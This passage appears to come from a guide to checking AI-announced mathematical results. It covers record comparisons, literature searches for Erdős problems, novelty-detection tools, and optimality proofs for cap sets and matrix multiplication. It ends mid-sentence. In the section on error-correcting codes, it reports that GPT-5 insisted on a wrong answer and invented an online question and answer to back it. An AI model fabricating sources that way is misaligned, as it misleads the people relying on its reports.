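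AlphaEvolve's scheme for ⟨4,5,6⟩ reached 90, beating the earlier record of 93, but Novikov and colleagues note that concurrent work had also reached 90. Manuel Kauers and Isaac Wood published that result in May 2025, the same month as the white paper.

The old value for ⟨2,4,5⟩ shows why it helps to read the original source. Novikov and colleagues cite a 1971 paper by John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr for 33 multiplications, whereas Moran and colleagues credit Hopcroft and Kerr with 32. Hopcroft and Kerr's formula for the number of multiplications needed to multiply a p×2 matrix by a 2×q matrix is (3pq + max(p, q))/2, rounded up. For p = 4 and q = 5, this is 32.5 rounded up to 33. The same number applies to ⟨2,4,5⟩ because the order of the three dimensions doesn't affect how many multiplications are needed. Novikov and colleagues therefore have the right value for the 1971 paper, although Kaporin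 had since announced 32.

One of the two shortfalls compares results found under different restrictions on the coefficients. For ⟨4,4,9⟩, AlphaEvolve needed 108 multiplications, while Alexey Smirnov had a scheme with 104. Smirnov's scheme uses √161, and Moran and colleagues proved that no change of coordinates makes its coefficients rational. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded all coefficients to whole or half numbers, so it could not have accepted any version of that scheme. The other shortfall was for ⟨6,6,6⟩, where AlphaEvolve needed 156 multiplications and the best known scheme needed 153. Novikov and colleagues report that their programs often ran out of memory for sizes beyond ⟨5,5,5⟩.

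### What happened to the other records

In May 2025, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. An October 2025 survey, *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025), listed 593, as did Georgiev and colleagues a month later. In April 2026, AI agents on EinsteinArena, a public platform where agents share and improve solutions, raised the bound to 604. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that the agents first reached 594 and then extended the construction.

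According to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), one agent submitted a promising construction on 8 April, but its spheres overlapped slightly, so it was not yet a valid record. Other agents reduced the overlap and finally moved the coordinates to exact values, which produced a valid arrangement by 11 April. Two papers from September 2026, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* and *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, still give 604 as the latest value.

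**Sums and differences.** This record lasted only days or weeks. The problem asks how much larger a set of differences can be than a set of sums. More precisely, it asks for the largest exponent θ for which there are arbitrarily large sets A and B of whole numbers such that A + B has at most a constant times |A| elements and A − B has at least roughly |A|^θ. A single finite set U of non-negative whole numbers that contains 0 can give a lower bound:

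θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 max(U) + 1).

For example, U = {0, 1, 3} has the six sums 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the seven differences from −3 to 3. The bound is 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. (The formula requires that U has no more than 2 max(U) + 1 differences, which is 7 here.)

In 2007 Katalin Gyarmati, François Hennecart and Imre Ruzsa proved a lower bound of 1.14465 on θ with a set of about 30,000 numbers. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that gives 1.1479 and one of 54,265 that gives 1.1584. Later in May 2025, another paper raised the bound to 1.173050, a slightly larger gain than AlphaEvolve's. Tao explains that the paper used a modified version of the 2007 construction with much larger parameters. The resulting set has more than 10^43546 elements, too many to list, so a tester has to check the formulas for the numbers of sums and differences instead. The best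 known upper bound on θ is 4/3.

**The uncertainty inequality.** Novikov and colleagues lowered the upper bound on a constant from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The constant concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mix of waves. If both are negative at zero, they cannot both become permanently positive very close to zero. The constant is the smallest possible product of the distances from zero at which each becomes permanently positive. AlphaEvolve followed an earlier paper's approach, adjusting the coefficients of a combination of three standard polynomials. Because the new bound was so close to the earlier one, Novikov and colleagues concluded that it supported the earlier paper's hypothesis that its construction was nearly optimal.

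Henry Cohn, David de Laat and Felipe Gonçalves reportedly have an unpublished bound of 0.3102. It would improve on 0.3523 by about 200 times as much as AlphaEvolve's bound did, and it would mean that the earlier construction was far from optimal. A search limited to a certain kind of object can stop improving because it has found the best object of that kind, even if much better objects of other kinds exist. A published catalogue would not have listed this bound, but a specialist might have known about it.

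ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, reports that a team beat several of AlphaEvolve's results within weeks, including some on circle packings and ratios of distances. The team wrote the problems as systems of equations and inequalities and gave them to FICO Xpress, a commercial optimisation solver. By April 2026, Together AI had listed 11 problems on which EinsteinArena had the best known results. AlphaEvolve had set records on seven of them in May 2025, including the distance ratio for 16 points, 21 circles in a rectangle and 12 hexagons in a hexagon.

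| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 multiplication on blocks | 49, or Kaporin's 48 | 48 | 48 (November 2026) |
| ⟨4,5,6⟩ multiplication | 93 | 90 | 90 (May 2025) |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 604 (September 2026) |
| Sums and differences | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.173050 (May 2025) |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3102 (unpublished) |
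| 26 circles, sum of radii | 2.634 | 2.635 | Improved in later decimals |
| 16 points, squared distance ratio | 12.890 | 12.8893 | Improved again by April 2026 |

Each date is the date of the value's source, so anyone quoting an older value as the current record should first look for newer results.

### Using public catalogues

For matrix multiplication, the main public record is the catalogue that Alexandre Sedoglavic keeps at the University of Lille. It has an entry for each size, with links to data files. The 4×4 entry lists 48 multiplications as the best known result and credits the people who found later variants, which helps a tester see which measure each variant improved.

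Cohn's *Table of kissing number bounds* (2024) covers dimensions 1 to 48. The table's page is dated 16 January 2024, before AlphaEvolve's result, so a tester should check the version of the file itself. The October 2025 survey that gave 593 refers readers to this table for newer values.

A problem can have earlier results even if published tables have no entry for it. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) explains that tables traditionally stopped at dimension 48 and resumed at dimension 64, until two independent papers began to fill the gap. A simple lower bound already existed for the missing dimensions. An arrangement in 48 dimensions also fits in any higher dimension, so the known arrangement of 52,416,000 spheres in dimension 48 gives a lower bound for all of them. A new arrangement in dimension 49 is an improvement only if it has more spheres than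 this.

New results can also appear so close together that a table doesn't yet include them. Both kissing number papers from September 2026 report improvements in dimension 25, so a tester has to compare their results with each other and with the older record.

Packomania covers circle packings, and Erich Friedman's Packing Center covers packings of many other shapes. Novikov and colleagues used Friedman's site for several of their comparisons. Its values often have only three or four decimals, so to check a small gain you may need to get the old packing's coordinates or ask whoever found it.

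A live leaderboard such as EinsteinArena's is more current, but a new solution must beat the leader by a minimum amount to take first place. This threshold keeps out numerical noise but can also exclude a tiny, genuine improvement. The top entry can also change quickly. While Together AI was writing its announcement, another agent took the lead on one of the problems it described.

Sometimes an announcement gives too little information for a comparison. Davis pointed out that Novikov and colleagues had published only the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve improved the record. Readers therefore could not check the roughly 75% of problems on which it reportedly matched the best known result. Georgiev and colleagues later described many more problems, including some on which AlphaEvolve did not match the best known result.

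### What a quick improvement shows

A record claim can be true when it is made even if somebody beats the record within weeks. The arrangement of 593 spheres did beat the published record of 592 in May 2025, although a later arrangement has 604. But an earlier result can undermine the claim. If Kaporin's scheme counts, 49 was already out of date when Novikov and colleagues used it for comparison.

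A quick improvement on a new record shows that the record was not close to the limit. It also suggests that the old record had lasted partly because few people had tried to beat it with modern computers. In the sums and differences problem, a method from 2007 with larger parameters beat AlphaEvolve's result, which makes it less plausible that the problem had needed a new kind of AI system.

People who improve a record after an announcement have an advantage over those who worked on it before. They know that an improvement is possible, they may have the new object to start from, and the publicity attracts more people and computing power. Their success therefore doesn't show that the first improvement was easy. Tao argues against treating successive improvements as a contest with winners and losers. He sees tools like AlphaEvolve as better at breadth than depth, able to scan many problems for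 places where the literature can be improved so that experts can then concentrate on those.

The number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices has held up better. People have removed the complex numbers from the scheme, reduced its additions and made it more accurate, but by November 2026 nobody had found a scheme that works on blocks of ordinary numbers with 47 multiplications. Eighteen months of attention without such a scheme is some evidence that 47 is hard to reach, though it may still be possible.

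## Searching for an earlier solution

A new packing or multiplication scheme can be compared with the existing record. Many other announced results answer a yes-or-no question, and the claim that the answer is new often relies on a catalogue that lists the problem as open. In October 2025, an AI system found published solutions to ten problems listed as open, and an OpenAI executive announced the solutions as if they were new.

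### The October 2025 announcement

The first posts were accurate. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had just "solved" (his quotation marks) Erdős problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), the mathematician Mark Sellke followed up with ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others.

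Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. "Previously unsolved" is a claim about the whole mathematical literature, whereas "listed as open" only describes an entry on a website. The word "found" added to the confusion because it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up. The Decoder criticised Bubeck for using the same ambiguous phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

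Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about, and "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) also quotes Bloom calling the search itself "already useful and impressive enough".

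OpenAI's written account followed on 20 November as part of a longer report, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke wrote the part on the Erdős problems, in a chapter on literature search. They describe the ten solutions as previously published and explain that "open" on the website roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems were labelled open.

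### What GPT-5 did find

Problem 339 shows why such a search is useful. It concerns sets A for which every large enough whole number is a sum of at most r elements of A. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sums of exactly r different elements must make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large enough N. Their question is in a 100-page paper full of other problems, and reading through the roughly 700 papers that cite it would take a very long time. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's web page, and it found the earlier solution on the first attempt.

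Sawhney and Sellke then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every other problem listed as open. Each prompt contained a link or a screenshot and an instruction to look for a solution despite the "open" label. They saw no invented references, although GPT-5 sometimes overrated partial progress. The final list has ten full solutions and partial progress on ten more problems, one fewer than in the posts. GPT-5 also contributed a new idea on problem 848, which led to a solution when combined with suggestions three people had already made on the website.

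Some of the finds required mathematical reading as well as retrieval. Problem 1043 is about the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. It asks whether the region's shadow on some line must have length at most 2. Christian Pommerenke had answered no in 1961, with a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line. But his answer is a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the argument for it is in a German paper from 1959. Even the 1961 paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, overlooked the comment. GPT-5 found it and translated the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

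The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Erdős asked about integrals of |f| raised to a negative power, where f is a function of a complex variable. The paper studies integrals of e^(−F) for a broader class of functions F, called subharmonic. Taking F to be a multiple of log |f| turns the paper's integral into the one Erdős asked about. This works only if the class includes functions that drop to minus infinity, because log |f| does so wherever f is zero. Sawhney and Sellke therefore had to confirm that the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allowed such values.

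For problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem about graphs in which any m vertices include two independent sets that together contain at least (1 − ε)m of them. It then supplied a missing step itself by noting that the larger set contains at least (1 − ε)m/2 vertices, which gives a partial answer to Erdős's question.

### How a published solution stays hidden

Feng and colleagues describe several other solutions that people had overlooked, each for a different reason. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered Problem 1089, but the paper's authors seemed unaware that they were resolving a question of Erdős's. Google's research agent Aletheia proved the result itself before people found the remark.

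Problem 397 was close to a contest exercise. It concerns the central binomial coefficients C(2n, n), which count the ways to choose n things out of 2n. The question is whether there are only finitely many cases in which a product of some of these numbers equals a product of others, using none twice. One such case is

C(4, 2) · C(12, 6) · C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) · C(8, 4) · C(100, 50).

On the left, the first two factors multiply to 6 × 924 = 5,544. On the right, they multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400. C(100, 50) is 3.96 times C(98, 49), and 1,400 × 3.96 is 5,544, so the two sides are equal. The same pattern works for every whole number a ≥ 2 if c = 8a² + 8a + 1:

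C(2a, a) · C(4a + 4, 2a + 2) · C(2c, c) = C(2a + 2, a + 1) · C(4a, 2a) · C(2c + 2, c + 1).

There are therefore infinitely many cases, and the answer is no. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same one. The problem later turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a search limited to research papers would have missed it.

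Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. Erdős asked whether every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference between two elements occurs twice. In a perfect difference set, every non-zero remainder modulo some number occurs exactly once as a difference. For example, the differences within {0, 1, 3} modulo 7 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. People usually start from the paper that poses a problem and look at later papers that cite it, so their search doesn't cover earlier papers.

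Problem 281 also had an earlier solution, but the AI's proof is different, so "new proof of a known result" would have been an accurate announcement.

Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians very rarely duplicate published results like this nowadays. They suggest that it happens so often with AI work on Erdős problems because many of the solutions were too simple to attract attention when people found them. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to four as they learned more about the literature. They think it plausible that people had found the remaining four too but never published them, in which case no literature search could find them.

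### Repeating a proof without knowing its source

A language model learns by adjusting its internal values until it predicts its training text well. It can retain an argument this way without retaining the source. When the model later writes a proof, readers may not be able to tell from the proof or the conversation whether the model worked it out or reproduced it from its training data.

This happened to Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan when they asked GPT-5 about an unpublished 2015 problem on error-correcting codes. Bubeck and colleagues include their experience as a cautionary tale. In terms of graphs, the problem is to find the smallest number of graphs on the same n vertices such that every group of two or more vertices has an odd number of connections among its members in at least one graph.

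With three vertices, one graph is enough. If it connects every pair, each pair has one connection and the whole group has three, both odd. One graph is not enough for four vertices, because it would have to connect every pair, giving the whole group six connections, which is even.

GPT-5 first insisted that the answer was about n, and it invented an online question and answer to support this. When challenged, it gave a correct proof that at least n/2 graphs are necessary, rounded down. The proof uses the Chevalley–Warning theorem. For equations modulo 2, this theorem states that the number of solutions is even if the degrees of the equations add up to less than the number of variables. One version of the argument goes as follows:

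1. Suppose n is even and there are r graphs, with r less than n/2. Give each vertex a variable that is 1 if the vertex is in the group and 0 if it is not.
2. In each graph, the number of connections within the group is then a polynomial of degree 2. Require all r of these polynomials to be even. The degrees add up to 2r, which is less than n, so the number of solutions is even.
3. The empty group and the n single vertices are solutions, because they contain no connections. That makes n + 1 solutions, which is an odd number, so there must be another.
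4. The other solution is a group of two or more vertices with an even number of connections in every graph, so r graphs are not enough.

If n is odd, the same argument works after leaving out one vertex.

Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a construction that needs exactly this many graphs. This gave them a complete answer to a question they had wondered about for years. They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. When asked about the question in a fresh conversation, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper and the theorem number. So it is worth asking for sources in a new session after a model has produced a proof.

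Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". For the four solutions that turned out to be rediscoveries, they read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it hadn't taken them directly from earlier publications. But reading the logs cannot rule out that the model had learned a solution during training.

Stronger evidence comes from questions whose answers appeared after the training data ended. In August 2025, Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that minimises a function in small steps. The paper proved that the method has a certain property for step sizes up to 1/L, where L depends on the function, and that the property can fail above 1.75/L. A second version proved the property up to 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro saw only the first version and proved the property up to 1.5/L. Its argument differed from the one in the second version,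 and Bubeck checked that it had not searched the web, so copying the published solution cannot explain the result.

### The dispute over "Ten advances"

A theorem can be new even if its proof depends on other people's uncredited ideas. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood said that the literature contained very similar ideas that the proof did not credit. She said that a person who knew those results and left them out would be committing professional malpractice.

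A larger dispute began on 1 August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from Astra, a then-unreleased model. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation at OpenAI's list prices, and Astra had formalised every argument in Lean. The original announcement said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

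Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports objections to two of the results. One result is a better upper bound on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. He called this research misconduct.

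The other result is the first group known not to be sofic. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a group without this property.

Astra's proof relies on two earlier theorems, which HUN-REN (2026), the Hungarian research network where one of their authors works, describes:

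- In 2016 Gábor Kun studied finite networks that approximate groups of a certain kind. He showed that they split into well-connected pieces after a negligible change.
- In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom showed that a good approximation on a single piece forces a strong condition on any group that commutes with the first.

Astra found a way to match the separate pieces to form a single piece to which the second theorem applies. It also chose a group that violates the condition, which gives the contradiction.

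Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argued that these two papers show people had not been stuck on the problem. He said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in their paper, and he blamed the company's publicity for the inaccurate claim. HUN-REN also notes that the manuscript names the two theorems as the main inputs to this part of the proof. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

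Computer scientist Henry Yuen reacted more warmly to another of the ten proofs, which extends his work on quantum games. In a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, he was gratified that the proof starts where his 2016 paper left off. OpenAI replied to the critics that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It planned small updates to the paper and changed the sentence about a decade without progress.

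The complaint about the non-sofic group concerns the announcement, which left out credit that the manuscript gave. Miller's complaint is about the manuscript itself, so it is more serious if he is right. Neither Miller nor Fournier-Facio claimed that somebody had already proved the theorem in question. The Lean proofs could not have prevented either problem, because Lean accepts a correct step regardless of who thought of it first.

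A search should therefore cover the main steps of a proof as well as its conclusion:

| Case | Was the result already in print? | Was the argument already in print? |
|---|---|---|
| The ten Erdős problems of October 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5's bound for codes | Yes | Yes |
| Problem 281 | Yes | No, the earlier proof is different |
| The non-sofic group | No earlier proof known | The two main inputs were |

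### A search procedure

These cases suggest the following procedure:

1. **Restate the result.** Write down equivalent forms, more general statements that would imply it, and the terms that other fields use. The solution to problem 515 was about subharmonic functions.
2. **Start from the original source.** Read the papers that cite it, but also search for work from before the problem's date. Hall's counterexample was older than problem 707.
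3. **Look beyond research papers in English.** Include contest problems, theses, online forums and other languages.
4. **Ask several AI models with web access.** Use a new session for each, give the full statement instead of a catalogue number, and explain that the "open" label may be wrong. Bloom's numbering began only in 2024, so it does not lead to older papers.
5. **Search for the proof's main steps.** Ask where each important lemma or construction first appeared.
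6. **Read every promising source.** Check that its theorem implies the result under its own definitions.
7. **Ask specialists before announcing anything.** They may know about unpublished work or a remark that no search would find.
8. **Keep a record.** Note the date, the queries, the places searched and the closest results.

Searching for an earlier solution can take longer than checking the proof. For Feng and colleagues, the hardest step was finding out whether solutions were already in the literature. Sharing the solutions privately with outside experts lowered their count of new results, and so did publishing the paper.

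Publishing a search that found nothing helps other people too. After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began reporting on the Erdős Problems website when AI models had found no earlier solution to a problem. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. A search that does find an earlier solution is just as useful. When people on social media announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved problem 333, Feng and colleagues could correct them quickly because Aletheia had already found the published solution.

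### What automated searches find

Tao also started a web page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. A Scientific American article quoted by Human Progress reports that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025. Most of this help was literature search. In many other cases, models had combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof for an unsolved problem with little human input. The list includes many neglected problems, so these proportions may not apply to famous ones, which more people have followed closely.

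*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* describes an AI pipeline that scanned the source files of preprints on Banach spaces, a type of infinite-dimensional space, for open problems and then tried to solve them. The researchers expected that known results would already implicitly answer some of these problems. They chose this field because checking a solution requires someone who knows its literature.

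*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* relied on people to choose the problems for its five main results. Two specialists proposed four of them, and one of the authors proposed the fifth. The problem descriptions include related results that were already known. For example, one problem concerns infinite sequences of vectors of length 1 in complex spaces. Mathematicians already knew that every infinite-dimensional space has such a sequence with all distances greater than 1, even after the vectors are multiplied by complex numbers of absolute value 1. They also knew that in certain spaces the distances can all be at least 1 + ε for some fixed ε > 0. The remaining problem was to prove this for every infinite-dimensional space. A description like this gives specialists more specific statements to correct than a bare claim of novelty would.

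Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to automate the whole judgement with a program called AViD. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the statements in a paper into Lean.
2. Lean's automatic tools try to prove each one. If they succeed, the program marks the statement as trivial.
3. The program searches Mathlib, Lean's main library, and then two indexes of theorems in ordinary language. One has 9.2 million statements, mainly from preprints. The other has 8.07 million from textbooks and journal articles dating back to 1826.
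4. A language model compares the closest matches with the statement. If none is equivalent, more general or more specific, the program declares the statement new.

Porto tested the program using papers whose authors had withdrawn them because the results were already known. He studied five of these and five other papers closely. The program translated seven of the ten, including four of the withdrawn ones. Porto judged those four translations faithful, but the program did not find the earlier result for any of them.

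The main problem was missing entries in the indexes. Of the 26 withdrawn papers in Porto's larger collection, 12 named the earlier work. He searched both indexes for each of these 12 works by name and found none, so a better comparison method would not have helped. Most of the works were from before 1991, including a result that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928. GPT-5's web searches reached further, leading to Pommerenke's papers from 1959 and 1961.

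The program also rejected papers for invalid reasons. It first rejected a 2012 paper because of a similar but later one, from 2018. It also counted three papers as duplicates of themselves after finding them in the indexes. Porto fixed both errors, and the program then classified the 2012 paper as new, although its author had withdrawn it as a duplicate.

### Testing with unpublished problems

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, tries to avoid the need for a search. Its organisers use questions that mathematicians have solved in their own work but that have never appeared online. A system that solves one cannot simply have looked up the organisers' solution. In the first round, the organisers released ten questions and temporarily withheld the answers. In the second, they gave ten new questions to four AI systems, each of which had one attempt and no further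 help.

This doesn't guarantee that nobody else has published a solution. Guruswami and Gopalan's question was unpublished too, but Alon had already answered it. According to Porto, the systems in the second round did better on problems that resembled published results. In several cases, they adapted an earlier proof line by line, including its notation, without citing it. Jiang and colleagues note that First Proof assesses attribution separately from correctness.

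The method is useful for measuring what AI systems can do, because the organisers can choose the questions, but it cannot help someone judge an announced solution to a problem that has been public for decades.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose that half of all AI solutions to a certain kind of problem have an earlier published solution, and that a search finds 80% of those earlier solutions. Out of 100 AI solutions, 50 then have an earlier solution, and the search finds it for 40 of them. The search finds nothing for the other 10 or for the 50 that have no earlier solution. So when a search finds nothing, the chance that an earlier solution exists is 10 out of 60, or about 17%.

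In general, if p is the share of solutions with a precedent and s is the share of precedents that the search finds, the remaining chance is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

With p = 50% and s = 95%, this is about 5%. The table gives the chance that remains under other assumptions:

| Assumed share with a precedent | Search finds 50% | Search finds 80% | Search finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
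| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 67% | 44% | 17% |

For an obscure Erdős problem, 50% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an AI's answer has a precedent. In the audit by Feng and colleagues, Aletheia itself worked out eight full or partial answers to problems as intended, and four turned out to have a precedent. The true share could be higher, since people may have missed precedents for the other four. The chance is probably much lower for a famous problem that many specialists are working on.

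The success rate of a search is harder to estimate, but the October 2025 search gives a rough idea. Sawhney and Sellke searched for solutions to every problem then listed as open and found ten that had already been published. By February 2026, Feng and colleagues had reported earlier solutions to nine other problems, all numbered 1105 or lower. The catalogue had 1105 problems at the end of October. If all nine were in it when Sawhney and Sellke searched, they found at most 10 of 19 published solutions, or 53%. At that rate, a search that found nothing would lower a 50% chance of an earlier solution only to about 32%. Newer models may do better.

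A tester can also test a search on problems whose obscure solutions are already known. The ten problems from October would make this too easy, because they are the ones whose solutions an AI search found. Solutions that specialists noticed without such a search would be a fairer test. The tester should also ensure that the model cannot find a web page reporting the discovery.

A second search helps most if it covers different sources. If two searches each find 80% of precedents and their misses are unrelated, together they would find 96%. But if both use the same index, they will miss the same papers. Searching Porto's two indexes again would add nothing for precedents like the 12 he looked up.

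### The wording used for problem 728

The write-up of problem 728 is much more careful than Weil's post. Sothanaphan calls the problem the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". Here Sothanaphan describes what people believed in January 2026, without claiming that no earlier solution exists.

The write-up's section on related literature also explains how close earlier work had come. Carl Pomerance had proved that for any fixed k, the number n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n. The new proof uses similar methods to show that the binomial coefficient C(n + k, k) divides C(2n, n) for infinitely many n, where k grows like the logarithm of n instead of staying fixed. Sothanaphan credits a forum participant called KoishiChan with the literature search and Tao with finding further papers.

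Barreto later stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work. Pomerance then extended his own method and reached similar results. The write-up already showed where the ideas came from, so neither development required a correction.

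## Establishing that nothing better exists

A result can be correct, new and better than every earlier one and still be far from the best possible. FunSearch's list of 512 points in eight dimensions would pass the check that it is a cap set even if a cap set of 700 points existed. Showing that a value is optimal also requires a bound certificate, which is evidence that no object does better. A program can sometimes check this certificate as exactly as it checks the object itself.

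### Why five points are too many

The four points checked earlier, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), form a cap set in the plane of nine points. Five points never do:

1. Suppose five points form a cap set. Split the plane into three parallel lines of three points each. No line contains three of the five points, so the lines contain two, two and one.
2. Let p be the point that is alone on its line. Four lines go through p, and together they cover the whole plane. The other four chosen points are therefore on the other three lines through p.
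3. By the pigeonhole principle, two of those four points are on the same line through p. Together with p, they make three points on a line, which is a contradiction.

Together with the example of four points, this proves that 4 is the maximum.

The splitting also works in higher dimensions. A cap set divides into three parallel slices, each a cap set one dimension lower, so the maximum size at most triples with each added dimension. The largest cap set in five dimensions has 45 points, so this crude limit allows 135 in six dimensions, but the true maximum is 112. In some directions, the slices of a 112-point cap set have 45, 45 and 22 points.

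Six is the highest dimension for which mathematicians know the maximum. Thackeray (2022), in *The cap set problem*, proves that no cap set in seven dimensions has 289 points, so eight dimensions allow at most 3 × 288 = 864. A standard argument that compares the slices in all directions at once does better. If a space has N points and cap sets one dimension lower have at most m points, a cap set has at most

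N(3m + 1) / (N + 3m)

points. In the plane, N = 9 and m = 2 give 4.2, so the maximum is 4. In eight dimensions, N = 6,561 and m = 288 give 764. The true maximum is therefore somewhere between 512 and 764.

### Exhaustive search with a logged proof

A scheme that multiplies 3×3 matrices with 22 multiplications has 22 × 27 = 594 coefficients. In arithmetic modulo 2, each is 0 or 1, so there are about 10¹⁷⁹ candidates. A search can cover them all only by ruling out huge groups at once, and its log must record a checkable reason for excluding each group.

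Wang (2026), in *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields*, explains one way to prove that no better algorithm exists, using the multiplication of 2×2 matrices modulo 2 as an example. Suppose six multiplications were enough. The left factor of each multiplication is a sum of some entries of the first matrix, A. Restricting A to matrices for which one of these sums is zero removes that multiplication and leaves at most five. Up to symmetry, there are only two such restricted problems, one where A has a zero in one corner and one where A is symmetric. Both still need at least six multiplications, so six cannot be enough for unrestricted A. The bounds for the restricted problems come from still smaller ones. There are ten problems in total for 2×2 matrices and 496 for 3×3 matrices.

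Wang's search took about 40 minutes on a laptop to prove that multiplying two 3×3 matrices modulo 2 requires at least 20 multiplications. The proof's certificate takes seconds to verify, and another researcher has verified it with a checker written from scratch in a different programming language.

Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3×3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, needed far more computation to rule out a scheme with 22 multiplications. There are 511 possible left factors, and Tomar proves that the 22 in a scheme must all be different and meet several other conditions. A program then listed every set of 22 that meets these conditions, 75,327,600 in all when sets related by symmetry are counted once. For each set, another search looked for right factors and output coefficients that would complete the scheme and found none.

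Someone checking a proof like this has to confirm several things:

- **The list covers every case.** This includes the symmetry argument that allows the search to skip cases.
- **Every case has a valid refutation.** A missing or wrong log entry could hide a better object.
- **The search can recognise a solution.** Tomar tested this by giving the completion search the left factors of a known 23-multiplication scheme, both for the full problem and for 12 simpler versions. It found a completion in all 13 cases.

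Tomar's certificates took up about 13 terabytes, so the project checked them as the search produced them and then deleted nearly all of them. Most of the checks ran as compiled code, which is 100 to 1,000 times faster than Lean's kernel but requires trusting the compiler. Tomar also found that Lean accepted a proof of a false statement when it used an outdated compiled version of a small test checker. The project therefore used hashes (digital fingerprints) to confirm that each check had used the right code.

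Tomar then produced another proof in which the kernel makes every check. It took about 530,000 processor-hours, or 60 years on a single processor. Most of its detailed data is gone too, so an independent tester would have to regenerate that data first.

### Linear and semidefinite programming bounds

Spheres can move continuously, so nobody can list every arrangement of them. Instead, mathematicians look for a function that limits all arrangements at once.

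Take N spheres that touch a central sphere, and represent each by a vector of length 1 pointing from the centre to the point of contact. Any two of these vectors are at least 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is at most 1/2. The certificate is a polynomial f with two properties:

- f(t) is zero or negative for every t from −1 to 1/2.
- f is a combination of Gegenbauer polynomials with no negative coefficients and a positive constant coefficient f₀. These are standard polynomials that depend on the dimension. If one adds up any of them over the dot products of all pairs in a set of unit vectors, the total is never negative.

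The bound then takes only a few steps:

1. Add up f(x·y) over all N² ordered pairs, including those with x = y.
2. Pairs of different vectors contribute at most zero, and the N pairs with x = y contribute f(1) each. The total is therefore at most N·f(1).
3. The constant part contributes f₀N², and the other parts contribute at least zero. The total is therefore at least f₀N².
4. So N is at most f(1)/f₀.

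In eight dimensions, one can use

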